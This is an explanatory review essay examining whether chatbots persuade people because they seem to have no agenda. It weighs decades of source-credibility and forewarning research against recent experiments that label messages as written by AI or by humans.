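# Do chatbots persuade because they seem to have no agenda?

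## Why a speaker's motive matters to a listener

Source credibility is how believable a speaker seems, apart from the quality of the argument. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1940s, and for most of that time the speakers were people, newspapers or magazines. Much of the subject concerns motive, because listeners tend to discount a claim when the speaker would profit from being believed. Chatbots raise new questions about motive because they will argue for almost anything and seem to have nothing to gain from it.

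Suppose a town has to vote on a gravel quarry. A lobbyist for the quarry company tells a resident that the pit will bring eighty jobs and that water sprays will keep the dust down. The resident then hears the same two points from a neighbour and from a chatbot. Most people would still be warier of the lobbyist, because the company pays the lobbyist to win the vote. The neighbour's motive is less clear, since she may own a truck the quarry could hire or have a son who needs work. The chatbot has no such interests, and a resident could easily conclude that it has no reason to slant its answer.

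The claim that chatbots persuade because they seem to have no agenda has three parts: people believe the chatbot wants nothing, this belief makes them less wary, and they therefore change their minds more than they would if an interested party said the same words. An agenda here is an aim that is achieved when the listener comes to believe or do a particular thing. The aim may belong to the speaker or to someone behind the speaker, such as the quarry company. A speaker with nothing to gain from the listener's belief is disinterested, but may still care about the subject and may still be wrong.

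Any one of these links could fail while the others hold. Residents might think the chatbot neutral and still check its figures. They might drop their guard and still find the argument weak. Or the chatbot might persuade them for a different reason, such as having more facts available than the lobbyist. Whether people apply the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are free of human motives, is a question specific to machines. But seventy years of research on human speakers can help answer whether a suspected motive reduces a speaker's influence, and by how much.

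### What a listener can doubt

Researchers usually divide credibility into competence and trustworthiness. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. A competent source is able to make valid statements on a topic, and a trustworthy source is willing to pass on correct information. Most other researchers call competence "expertise".

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) put a similar distinction in statistical terms. They define expertise as the correlation a listener perceives between a source's reports and what later checking shows to be true. Bias concerns the average difference, positive or negative, that the listener expects between the report and the truth. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, but its owner can subtract the two kilos, whereas a scale that varies at random is useless even if its average is exactly right.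 Similarly, a listener who knows which way a speaker leans, and how far, can still learn a good deal from that speaker.

Perceived bias is the belief that a source leans to one side. It does not imply dishonesty, which means saying what one does not believe. A party activist who reads only her own side's newspapers may be completely sincere and still badly biased. A stranger at the bus stop who has no stake in the quarry and no idea how dust behaves is neutral but of no use as a guide. Persuasive intent is the aim of changing the listener's mind rather than informing it. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking has strong persuasive intent, but she need not lie or slant the evidence, and the patient is the one who benefits.

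Even if a chatbot wanted nothing, that would remove only one of the reasons it might mislead a listener. Huschens and colleagues point out that language models learn mostly from uncurated internet text, which contains errors, fictions and biases. A system with no aims could therefore still be wrong, like the sincere activist or the stranger at the bus stop, so its lack of a motive doesn't show that it is accurate.

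### The same article from Oppenheimer and from *Pravda*

Some of the earliest evidence came from US Army orientation films. Viewers who took a film for propaganda changed their opinions less than viewers who thought its purpose was to inform. But Hovland and Weiss (1951) pointed out in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* that people who suspect the mass media may be hard to persuade whatever they watch. To find out whether the suspicion itself made viewers harder to persuade, the experimenters had to choose which source each person saw.

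The subjects were students in a history course at Yale. They first filled in what looked like a national opinion survey, which also asked them to rate the trustworthiness of a long list of writers and publications. Five days later, a guest lecturer handed out booklets of four short articles. The articles asked whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine, whether the steel industry had caused the steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either version could be credited at the end to either of two sources. For the submarine article, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the students rated trustworthy, and *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which 1 percent rated trustworthy.

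Hovland and Weiss then counted how often students moved toward an article's position and subtracted the cases in which they moved away. The net figure was 23.0 percent of readings under a trusted name and 6.6 percent under a distrusted one. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers on four-question quizzes. Distrust reduced acceptance but not learning, a reaction the paper describes as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it."

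Four weeks later the advantage had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped to a net 12 percent, and agreement with the distrusted ones had climbed to 14. Hovland and Weiss preferred the explanation that readers had stopped connecting the content with its source, so they no longer thought of the reason for rejecting it. This delayed rise became famous as the sleeper effect, but Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven replications with 656 people and never found it. They did find that messages from credible sources lost force over time when people had not been ready to argue back. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues therefore distinguish a true sleeper effect, in which a distrusted message gains ground, from a relative one, in which the trusted message fades and the distrusted message, weaker from the start, stays roughly level.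 Either pattern closes the gap, so a distrusted source's disadvantage may not last.

The Yale experiment is weaker evidence about motive than its fame suggests. Its main analysis rests on 61 students and 244 readings. The effect was large for submarines (36 percent against zero) but slightly reversed for cinemas, where a movie-gossip columnist moved more readers than *Fortune* magazine. Oppenheimer also knew far more physics than the editors of *Pravda*, so expertise and trustworthiness changed together. There was also no neutral source, and Hovland and Weiss acknowledge that they could not tell whether trust had increased persuasion or distrust had reduced it. This matters a great deal for chatbots, because they are said to persuade by avoiding the distrust that usually makes a speaker less persuasive.

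### Speakers with nothing to gain

Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger found a neater way to isolate the effect of intent in 1962. They took Stanford students on a tour of a psychology laboratory and invited them to try "blind listening" on graduate students chatting in the next room. The chat was a six-minute tape in which the speakers said that the link between smoking and lung cancer was a misconception and that smoking might even do some good by releasing tension. Half the groups believed that the speakers knew they had listeners, while the other half believed they were eavesdropping. A week later the students answered what looked like a medical survey from the National Institutes of Health, which included four questions on smoking and cancer. Those who thought they had overheard the conversation had moved further toward the speakers' view.

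Every listener heard the same words on tape from speakers with the same expertise. The only difference was whether the speakers could have been talking for the listener's benefit. This is much closer to the quarry resident's situation than the comparison between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* is, though the resident typed a question and knows that the chatbot is answering it.

A speaker can also gain credibility by arguing against his own interests. In 1966 Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams attributed arguments about the power of the courts to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal convinced few readers when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, lists this among nine studies in which speakers who went against expectation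 generally seemed more honest and more expert, and were more persuasive, than speakers who did what was expected.

But she also reports a study by Koeske and Crano (1968), which included the neutral comparison that Hovland and Weiss had lacked. A speaker who said what people expected of him was slightly less credible than a speaker about whom people had no expectations, but just as persuasive. If that holds generally, much of the difference in these experiments comes from the influence speakers gain by saying something unexpected, and ordinary self-interest hurts a speaker less than one would think. A chatbot that merely seems to have no stake would not gain that influence, so its advantage over the lobbyist might be modest.

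To explain how listeners decide that a motive lies behind a message, Wood describes an experiment she ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, published the same year. Subjects read about a small western town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk its finances, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech for the environmental side. The experimenters varied what they told subjects about his past work, which had been for either industry or environmental interests, and about his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

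The two kinds of information, about the candidate's past and about his audience, raised different suspicions. A candidate with an environmentalist past might have a knowledge bias, meaning that his history distorts his view of the issue. A candidate speaking to environmentalists might have a reporting bias, meaning that he tells the crowd what it likes to hear. When the speech fitted the candidate's past, subjects judged him sincere but found him less persuasive than a candidate whose past suggested the opposite view. When it fitted the crowd's views, they judged him insincere and also found him unpersuasive. So listeners will discount a speaker they consider honest if they think his past has biased him.

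The reasoning behind this comes from the psychologist Harold Kelley. A speaker may take a position because of his character, his situation, or the facts. If character or situation explains the position well enough, the listener gives the facts less credit as a cause, which Kelley called discounting. If the speaker takes a position in spite of his past or his audience, the listener infers that the facts must have been strong and gives them extra credit, which Kelley called augmentation. Wood describes a sequence in which the listener forms an expectation, hears the message, works out why the speaker took that position, judges from this how biased the speaker is, and only then decides whether to change opinion.

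Kelley's scheme is the best theoretical support for the claim that chatbots persuade because they seem to have no agenda. If a listener believes a chatbot has no past loyalties and no audience to please, the facts are the only explanation left for what it told him.

Credibility does not always help, though. In *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) report two experiments in which a highly credible source could help, hurt or make no difference, depending on what the audience already thought. One possible explanation is that when an advocate seems less credible, people who already lean toward the position supply the arguments they think are missing. If so, being trusted might help a chatbot least when users already partly agree with it.

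### Knowing a persuader when you see one

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave listeners a reason for suspicion, but in daily life people have to notice one for themselves. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 1994, describes how they do it.

From childhood on, people form beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use, and how those tactics affect a person's feelings and attention. These beliefs are called persuasion knowledge, and people hold them alongside what they know about the topic and the particular speaker. This knowledge is usually inactive until something triggers it. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, give the example of a telephone caller whose greeting is a little too friendly. Friestad and Wright call this moment a change of meaning, because what had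 looked like warmth now looks like a tactic. The listener then asks what the caller wants and whether the tactic is fair, and chooses a response. They may argue back, discount the claim, or hang up, but they may also go along with the pitch because they already wanted what the caller is selling.

Later authors often simplify the persuasion knowledge model. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), for example, summarises the theory as the view that recognising the other side's persuasive intent creates resistance. The original model is broader. It describes how people cope with persuasion, and resistance is only one way to cope. For chatbots, the important part is what triggers this recognition. People may know that companies use software to sell things, but they won't apply that knowledge if nothing in a calm and helpful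 answer makes them see it as persuasion. On this account, people who lower their guard need not have decided to trust the chatbot; they may only have failed to recognise its answer as persuasion.

### Warnings

Listeners who don't suspect a speaker's motive on their own can be alerted to it by someone else. Psychologists use the term forewarning for telling people, before a message arrives, that it is meant to persuade them or what it will argue. In two of the best-known experiments on forewarning, from 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo warned people of the topic and position of a coming message and had them write down their thoughts while they waited. People used the time to think of objections (counterarguing) and to strengthen their own views. Wood and Quinn calculate effects of −0.74 and −0.75 for the two experiments, relative to groups that received neither warning nor message. The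 negative values mean that the warned people ended up further from the speaker's position than if nobody had tried to persuade them.

Those numbers are values of *d*, the difference between two groups' average attitudes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's attitudes spread. A minus sign means resistance. Wood and Quinn gathered 17 experiments comparing warned and unwarned people who got the same message, and the average was *d* = −0.38. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 65% of warned people were less persuaded than the average unwarned person. An earlier review of 12 studies by William Benoit (1998) also found that warnings reduce persuasion, with a correlation of 0.18.

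So a warning moderately weakens a message's effect, on average, but does not eliminate it. Across seven experiments that included a group given neither warning nor message, people who received both still finished slightly closer to the speaker's position than that group did (*d* = 0.21).

The most useful result also can't be seen in the average. It comes from six experiments that varied how much the topic mattered to people's own lives, often by telling students that a new university policy would start either soon or in the distant future.

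| Condition | Effect of the warning (*d*) |
|---|---|
| All 17 experiments | −0.38 |
| Topic touches people's own lives | −0.92 |
| Topic does not | −0.01 |
| An unrelated task fills the time between warning and message | 0.20, not distinguishable from zero |

When the outcome was remote, the warnings had no effect. In one study, by Apsler and Sears (1968), a warning about a remote policy even made students much *more* persuadable (*d* = 1.13). Resistance also disappeared in three experiments that distracted people with an unrelated task after the warning. Wood and Quinn conclude that to resist, people have to want to argue back and have the time and attention to do it. Reading a line of small print above a chat window while thinking about something else seems much like the conditions in which warnings failed.

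Warnings can temporarily backfire. Wood and Quinn ran a second analysis on 20 experiments that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message. People had already moved toward the position they were about to hear (*d* = 0.37). The shift was strong when they expected an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected a peer (−0.04), and it nearly disappeared once the experimenters called off the message. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their self-image, since someone who expects to be persuaded can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing early.

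Warnings that mentioned only an intent to persuade had an effect of −0.45, while warnings that gave the topic and position but not the intent had an effect of −0.42. This similarity is hard to reconcile with the idea that listeners react to motive. Perhaps people infer the intent once they hear that someone will argue against them, or perhaps they react to a threat to their opinion and care little about who gains. The old experiments cannot show which explanation is right. Their samples were also small, and results varied more between studies than chance would explain. A few results were extreme, although the average is still −0.34 without the three most deviant.

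Chaiken (1980) found that people with little at stake went by how likeable the speaker was, using rules of thumb such as "people generally agree with people they like", while people with something at stake responded to the number of arguments. This suggests that features of the speaker sway people who are not involved in the topic. Warnings, however, work on people who are involved, so "lowering one's guard" might describe two processes, a quick judgment that the source is fine and a failure to produce objections. A chatbot that seemed to have no agenda could benefit from the first when the user hardly cares about the topic, and from the second when the user cares very much.

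### How researchers measure a source's influence

Nearly all the evidence on chatbots comes from two kinds of experiment. In a source-label experiment, everyone reads the same text, and the researcher changes only the stated source, which may be true or false. The researcher assigns the labels at random, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, and a difference in their answers can be attributed to the label. The Yale booklets experiment used this method. In the quarry example, a researcher would give every resident the same two paragraphs about jobs and dust, with half the copies labeled "written by the company's lobbyist" and the rest "written by a chatbot".

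In a 2023 variant, Huschens and colleagues indicated the source through the page's appearance instead of a written label. They took the openings of four Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as malware and the US Senate, and had ChatGPT write entries of about the same length. They showed the texts to 606 people in ChatGPT's interface, in Wikipedia's, or as plain text. They varied the real author and the apparent source separately, so they could distinguish the effect of the writing from that of the page's appearance. The page's appearance made little difference to credibility. Readers found ChatGPT's text clearer and more engaging than the human text, and rated the two about the same for competence and trustworthiness.

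Such a design has two weaknesses. It often measures how credible people say a text is, but a speaker can lose credibility without losing influence, as Koeske and Crano's did. A label also changes many beliefs at once. "Written by AI" may make a text seem both more neutral and less knowledgeable, and if those effects cancel out, the researcher will find no effect. To isolate the effect of motive, an experimenter has to keep the speaker the same and vary only what people hear about its aims.

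In a before-and-after experiment, participants answer a question, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then answer again. The difference between the two answers is the attitude change. Orchinik and Rand ran two such studies with a total of 3,208 Americans. One used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy, and the other used Grok 4.5 to discuss fifteen political questions. Each conversation had to last at least three exchanges. The chatbot argued for a higher answer with people who began below 40, for a lower one with people who began above 60, and in a randomly chosen direction with everyone else.

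Among participants who got no warning, the average movement toward the chatbot's side was 8.4 points. The chatbot can't be credited with all of that. Suppose someone whose settled view is about 75 happens to click 85 the first time. If asked again, he will probably choose a number nearer 75, even if no one has argued with him. Since the chatbot always pushes people like him downward, this ordinary variation gets counted as persuasion. Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. Orchinik and Rand say their raw before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of cause and effect.

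Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned participants either to see a short notice before the conversation or to a comparison group that did not. The notice said that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and that people can prompt them to persuade. Random variation in people's answers, and any wish to please the researchers that they had before the notice, are the same in both groups on average. Subtracting one group's change from the other's therefore removes them and leaves the effect of the notice. That effect may still include some guessing about the study's purpose, because a notice about persuasion hints at it.

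## The view that chatbots persuade because they seem to have no agenda

Few people know how chatbots work, so anyone who thinks chatbots persuade because they seem neutral has to explain why people assume they are. The usual explanation is a habit of thought older than chatbots, which the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar named the machine heuristic in 2008. People who learn that a machine chose a news story conclude that the choice was objective and "free from ideological bias". A cue on the page, such as a line saying that a computer picked the story, brings this rule to mind, and they apply it without reasoning step by step.

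Sundar drew on an experiment that he and Clifford Nass published in 2001. Participants read identical online stories and rated their quality higher when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. But Waddell (2025) points out in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that participants did not rate the computer's selections higher for credibility, liking or representativeness. The computer's supposed role was also only to select stories, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers.

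Some people seem to apply the rule to chatbots. In the interviews for *When the source is a bot*, a dozen people who had used Microsoft's Bing Chat explained their trust in it in ways the researchers classed as the machine heuristic. The researchers saw nothing similar when people used Google. One participant said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" That sounds more like respect for the machine's knowledge than a belief that it takes no side. Many experiments on this view also have trouble separating the two.

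### Agents without goals

The marketing researchers TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek give a more specific account in *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* (2020). They argue that people think artificial agents have no goals or intentions of their own. In an earlier working paper, *The Impact of Artificial Agents on Persuasion* (2018), they also said that people see no free will in such agents.

Kim and Duhachek start from construal-level theory, which distinguishes abstract thinking about an action (why anyone would do it) from concrete thinking (how to do it). They reason that we ask why people act because people have reasons for what they do. A machine without goals only carries out tasks, so we focus on how it does them. They therefore predicted that an artificial agent would persuade better with instructions than with reasons, and tested this in several experiments with 1,668 people in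 total. In one, participants browsed a website on which either a human or an artificial doctor recommended sunscreen. According to Boston University's summary, *Artificial intelligence and persuasion*, the artificial doctor was more persuasive with concrete arguments than with abstract ones, while the type of argument made no difference for the human doctor.

Another experiment, which Kim described to UTS, his university in Sydney, is more directly about motive. Someone has $100 and offers you $20 of it, and if you refuse, neither of you gets anything. People often reject such an offer as unfair, but they were much more likely to accept it from an AI. Kim thinks this is because people don't suspect an algorithm of wanting to exploit them. He worries that a mortgage company could charge an unfairly high interest rate by saying that an algorithm had calculated it. The company would profit from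 the customer's trust, but the customer would be thinking about the algorithm, not the company.

The sunscreen result supports the view less than it first appears to. It compares two kinds of argument from the same machine, so it doesn't show that the machine was more persuasive than the human. Political arguments also mostly explain why people should support something, so if people think a machine has no reasons of its own, a chatbot arguing for universal healthcare should be at a disadvantage.

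Kim and Duhachek also found that the pattern depended on how much the agent could learn from its surroundings, since people don't expect machines to learn. Kim says that people were less likely to accept unfair offers from an AI when it had a human name or human-like features. Today's chatbots hold conversations and often have names, so people may think they have some of the goals that earlier artificial agents were assumed to lack.

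### The other side's argument, from a machine

The experiments that best support the view are more recent, and Duhachek worked on them too. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave people a message that argued against their own position on a political issue and was labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. The researchers preregistered all four studies, recording their plans in advance. The journal version lists 2,061 participants. The ratings below come from the conference version, which lists slightly more.

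The first two studies used a message about universal healthcare. In one, the supposed source was either ChatGPT or another participant, and in the other it was either ChatGPT or an expert on the topic.

| Average rating of the source | ChatGPT (study 1A) | Another participant | ChatGPT (study 1B) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
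| Persuasive intent | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

All six differences favour ChatGPT and are statistically significant. In the next study, a message about vaccination came from either Bard (Google's chatbot at the time) or a social media influencer. Participants again thought the AI less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. They also said they were more receptive to the message, more willing to share it and more interested in reading further.

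The last study was about gun control and compared PaLM 2, another Google model, with an advocacy group. People were again more receptive when they believed the message came from the AI, and they also felt slightly warmer towards the other side. On a feeling thermometer, which measures warmth towards a group, the average was 40.5 after the AI's message and 36.0 after the advocacy group's.

Tormala explains the results in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*. He says we dismiss people on the other side who try to convince us because we assume they are uninformed, biased and just want to win the argument. We make fewer of these assumptions about an AI. This is close to what Kelley called discounting.

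But the human sources in these studies were not very neutral. An advocacy group exists to persuade people, so a chatbot would be expected to seem less intent on persuading. An influencer depends on attention and may know nothing about vaccines. Even an expert can easily seem like an advocate when sending someone a one-sided message, and participants rated the expert's persuasive intent almost one point higher than the ordinary participant's. ChatGPT's rating hardly changed between the two studies, so the gap in perceived intent tripled, from 0.42 to 1.28, mostly because the human source was different.

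The ordinary participant is the fairest comparison, and the difference in perceived intent to persuade was small. People rated ChatGPT 5.17 and the participant 5.59, so they thought ChatGPT was trying to persuade them almost as much as a person would. The gap in informativeness was twice as large, at 0.86, and the main difference between the two was that ChatGPT seemed to know more.

A person who argues for the other side's policy also looks like a member of the other side, while a chatbot making the same argument does not. This difference has little to do with motive, because readers might dislike hearing from an opponent even if they thought the opponent had nothing to gain. Without a baseline, such as a message with no named source or one from a reference work, it is hard to say whether the AI label made people more receptive or the human labels made them less so. Hovland and Weiss had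 the same uncertainty about Oppenheimer and *Pravda*.

Receptiveness also differs from persuasion. It is a person's own report of how open they felt, and someone can feel open to an argument and still reject it. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary. People also do not always rate AI sources this favourably. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern.

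### Why the mediation result does not settle the cause

Lu and colleagues also offer statistical evidence that these perceptions explain the effect. For the vaccination study, they ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a label's effect occurs through a third factor, such as perceived intent.

The first step in the calculation is to measure how much the AI label changes perceived intent. The second is to measure how receptiveness varies with perceived intent among people who saw the same label. The indirect effect is the product of the two. Suppose that the AI label lowers perceived intent by 0.5 points, and that people are 0.4 points more receptive for each point less intent they perceive. The indirect effect is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. Lu and colleagues analysed bias, informativeness and persuasive intent together and found that all three helped to explain the effect.

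The second step is a problem because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not readers' perceptions of intent. A reader who finds the argument good may decide afterwards that its source must be fair. A good-natured reader may rate every source kindly and also feel open to most arguments. Either would produce the 0.4 in the example even if perceived intent had no influence on receptiveness.

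In Waddell's experiment on news articles, readers who rated an article one point more biased also rated it 0.43 points less credible. But telling readers that an algorithm had written the article did not reliably change how biased they thought it was. The correlation between perceived bias and credibility appeared anyway, so it does not show why people respond to AI as they do.

Including three perceptions in the same analysis also makes their effects hard to separate. People who think a source is well informed probably also tend to think it fair, so their answers are correlated. How the analysis divides the effect between the perceptions depends partly on how well the questions measure each one. Even if the mediation result were exactly right, some of the effect would come from informativeness, which concerns expertise rather than motive.

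*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) avoided these problems by varying what people heard about the chatbot's leanings. Short messages implied that ChatGPT favoured the other party, and the strongest of them reduced persuasion by 28 percent.

### AI as a political referee

Fact-checking is a good test of whether seeming neutral helps a source persuade, because partisans often suspect fact-checkers of taking sides. Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023), in *AI as an Apolitical Referee*, showed 645 Americans a social media post with false information about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a correction. A label attributed the correction to human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts and an AI working together. Partisans tend to find a correction less credible when it clears the other party of a false charge. This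 bias was significantly smaller when the label named an AI or a crowd, but it remained when the label named experts, alone or with an AI.

The result for the mixed label fits the view well. The partisan reaction remained when people knew that human experts were involved, as if they assumed the experts had political leanings. The result for the crowd is harder to reconcile with the view, because a crowd consists of people. Perhaps the advantage comes from being hard to assign to a party, in which case a machine is only one of several sources that have it.

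The AI label made the two parties' reactions to fact-checks more alike, but according to the Institute for Public Relations, human experts were still the most trusted source in this experiment. The same three researchers report a similar reduction in partisan bias for corrections about COVID-19 in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2023).

Later studies disagree about who responds to AI fact-checkers. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, recruited 1,450 Republicans and showed them invented posts that endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Overall, fact-checking labels reduced engagement with the false posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5 percent. Labels from an AI worked best, while those from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. As a possible explanation, Hegemann suggests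 that Republicans may see AI as less biased.

Jason Thatcher and two colleagues found nearly the reverse in experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) reports that AI fact-checkers beat human ones mainly among progressives, while conservatives responded about equally to both. Thatcher thinks progressives may trust the technology more. They could do so without thinking about the fact-checker's motives.

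The largest of these projects found little difference between the labels. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people. Fact-checks helped readers tell true claims from false ones even when readers knew AI was involved. Only in some cases did knowing this make Republicans see the fact-checks as less politically biased.

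### AI as a reporter

News experiments test the same idea with longer texts. Many study hostile media perception, the tendency of committed partisans to see even balanced coverage as slanted against them. Waddell describes an experiment by Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2023) on abortion news, in which an automated byline reduced this perception, apparently because readers thought the source was less biased.

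But readers can think a source is less biased and still not trust it. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), an experiment on political news, people thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but trusted the human journalists more. Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) found that an AI label made news less credible to readers without making them feel more manipulated. If people trust a source only because they suspect no motive, the readers in both studies should have trusted AI news more than they did.

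Waddell's own experiment casts doubt on how common the machine heuristic is. In July 2023, 820 Americans read a story about the weather or the stock market under the byline of either a human reporter or an algorithm. Some versions added a contentious claim, such as that President Biden's policies had caused the market's gains. Readers rated the reporter and the algorithm about equally biased, even in the contentious versions. When asked directly, they tended to disagree that a story by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias, with an average agreement of 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

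People could reject such a sweeping statement and still think a machine is fairer than a particular journalist. Waddell also notes that people may use a rule of thumb without being aware of it. But when the instructions drew attention to the author, nearly everyone remembered who it was, and readers found the human's story *more* credible than the algorithm's. Without that instruction, only about half could remember the byline.

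Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) put the view to its hardest test in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* They showed 2,011 Americans pairs of invented Facebook posts with news headlines and asked half of them which post was more trustworthy. The posts came from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News", which supposedly published only AI-generated stories. If people valued a machine's neutrality, they should at least have preferred the AI outlet to the other party's channel.

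When a post came from a channel on the reader's own side, readers chose it 64 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for posts from the AI outlet and 40 percent for those from the other side's channel. The pattern was the same for abortion and immigration as for less divisive subjects, and it held even among people who trusted AI in general. Participants chose between headlines and did not read an argument, so the experiment offers little evidence about how they would respond to a chatbot in conversation. But it does show that many readers prefer a source that leans their way to one that supposedly has no leanings.

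Hye Min Kim, Eun-Ju Lee and Jin Won Park pooled 31 studies of news labels and found that AI labels slightly lowered credibility. One reason may be that people who apply the machine heuristic expect machines to write objectively. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* describes an experiment by Tandoc, Yao and Wu in which an AI author lost credibility when it seemed to write non-objectively. A chatbot that argues for one side may violate the same expectation, although the one-sided messages in the experiments by Lu and colleagues don't seem to have had this problem.

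### When people want an impartial judge

Experiments on hiring and admissions help explain why AI does well against some human sources and badly against others. In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022), 118 people imagined applying for two jobs, one where a human resources manager would decide and one where an AI would. They rated the AI as more impartial, with an average of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the manager is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). Yet 76.7 percent preferred the manager. One participant objected that the AI "doesn't take into account my charm", and people thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager.

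A second study, with 369 people, varied what participants knew about the human's bias. The alternative was always an AI described as ignoring characteristics such as race, gender and age.

| What participants knew about the human decision-maker | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biased in their favour | 63% | 37% |
| Biased against them | 19% | 81% |
| Biased, but in an unknown direction | 37% | 63% |

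People wanted impartiality mainly when they expected the human to be against them. In a third study, 318 participants imagined being either respected or looked down on in their profession. Only 19.3 percent of those who imagined being respected wanted an AI interviewer, compared with 41.4 percent of those who imagined being looked down on. Most people in both groups chose the human manager.

Choosing who will judge a job application is different from deciding whether to believe an argument, but the same preference would explain much of the evidence on persuasion. Lu and colleagues found that the AI did well compared with humans who argued against the participants' views. Zoizner and colleagues also included sources on the reader's own side, and these did much better than the AI. So a chatbot's apparent neutrality may help it much more when the alternative is an opponent than when the alternative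 is someone on the reader's own side.

Claudy and colleagues suggest that trust in an AI's impartiality may depend on trust in the "calibrators behind the AI", the people who set it up and choose what goes into it. They did not ask what people thought of these calibrators. A resident who thinks the chatbot has no stake in the quarry might change their mind on learning that the quarry company wrote its instructions.

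## The view that the arguments persuade, whoever is thought to make them

On this view, chatbots persuade because they assemble relevant facts quickly, and what people believe about the speaker adds little. Perhaps the resident changes her mind about the quarry because of what the chatbot tells her, and would do so whoever told her. A chatbot can produce dust readings from similar pits, employment figures for the county and an answer to her question about lorries within seconds. The lobbyist could use the same material but would have to find it first.

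If that is right, a message should persuade about as well whatever name is on it, but changing its words should make a large difference. Researchers have tried changing each while keeping the other the same.

### The same words under another name

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, some other belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds of chat. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others an "expert", and varied whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like style. Among the 955 people in the final sample, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the style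 made a significant difference.

A result like that may only mean the sample was too small, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. The simpler model used only the type of belief and the person's starting confidence. The larger one added the label, the writing style and all their interactions. The data were about 518,000 times more probable under the simpler model. But the larger model had six extra terms, and the calculation penalises it for all of them together. If each contributed equally, the factor for each would be about nine, which is decent evidence against an effect of the label but much weaker than the combined figure.

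The "expert" label also didn't specify that the expert was human. In their comments afterwards, 45 percent of that group clearly described their partner as a person and 21 percent suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

More people believed the labels in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They attributed the message to an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. Of the people who saw a label, 92 percent believed it.

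The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human expert label, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). The average shift differed by only 0.11 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label.

Going by the upper end of that interval, if seeming neutral gave the AI an advantage over a human expert, the net benefit was probably no more than 0.8 points out of nearly 10. This is evidence against the view that apparent neutrality accounts for most of a chatbot's influence.

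The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 3 points, almost a third of the total change, so it could have missed a smaller one. When they left out people who didn't believe the label, the human expert's lead grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, and older participants moved about 3 points less under the AI label than under the human one.

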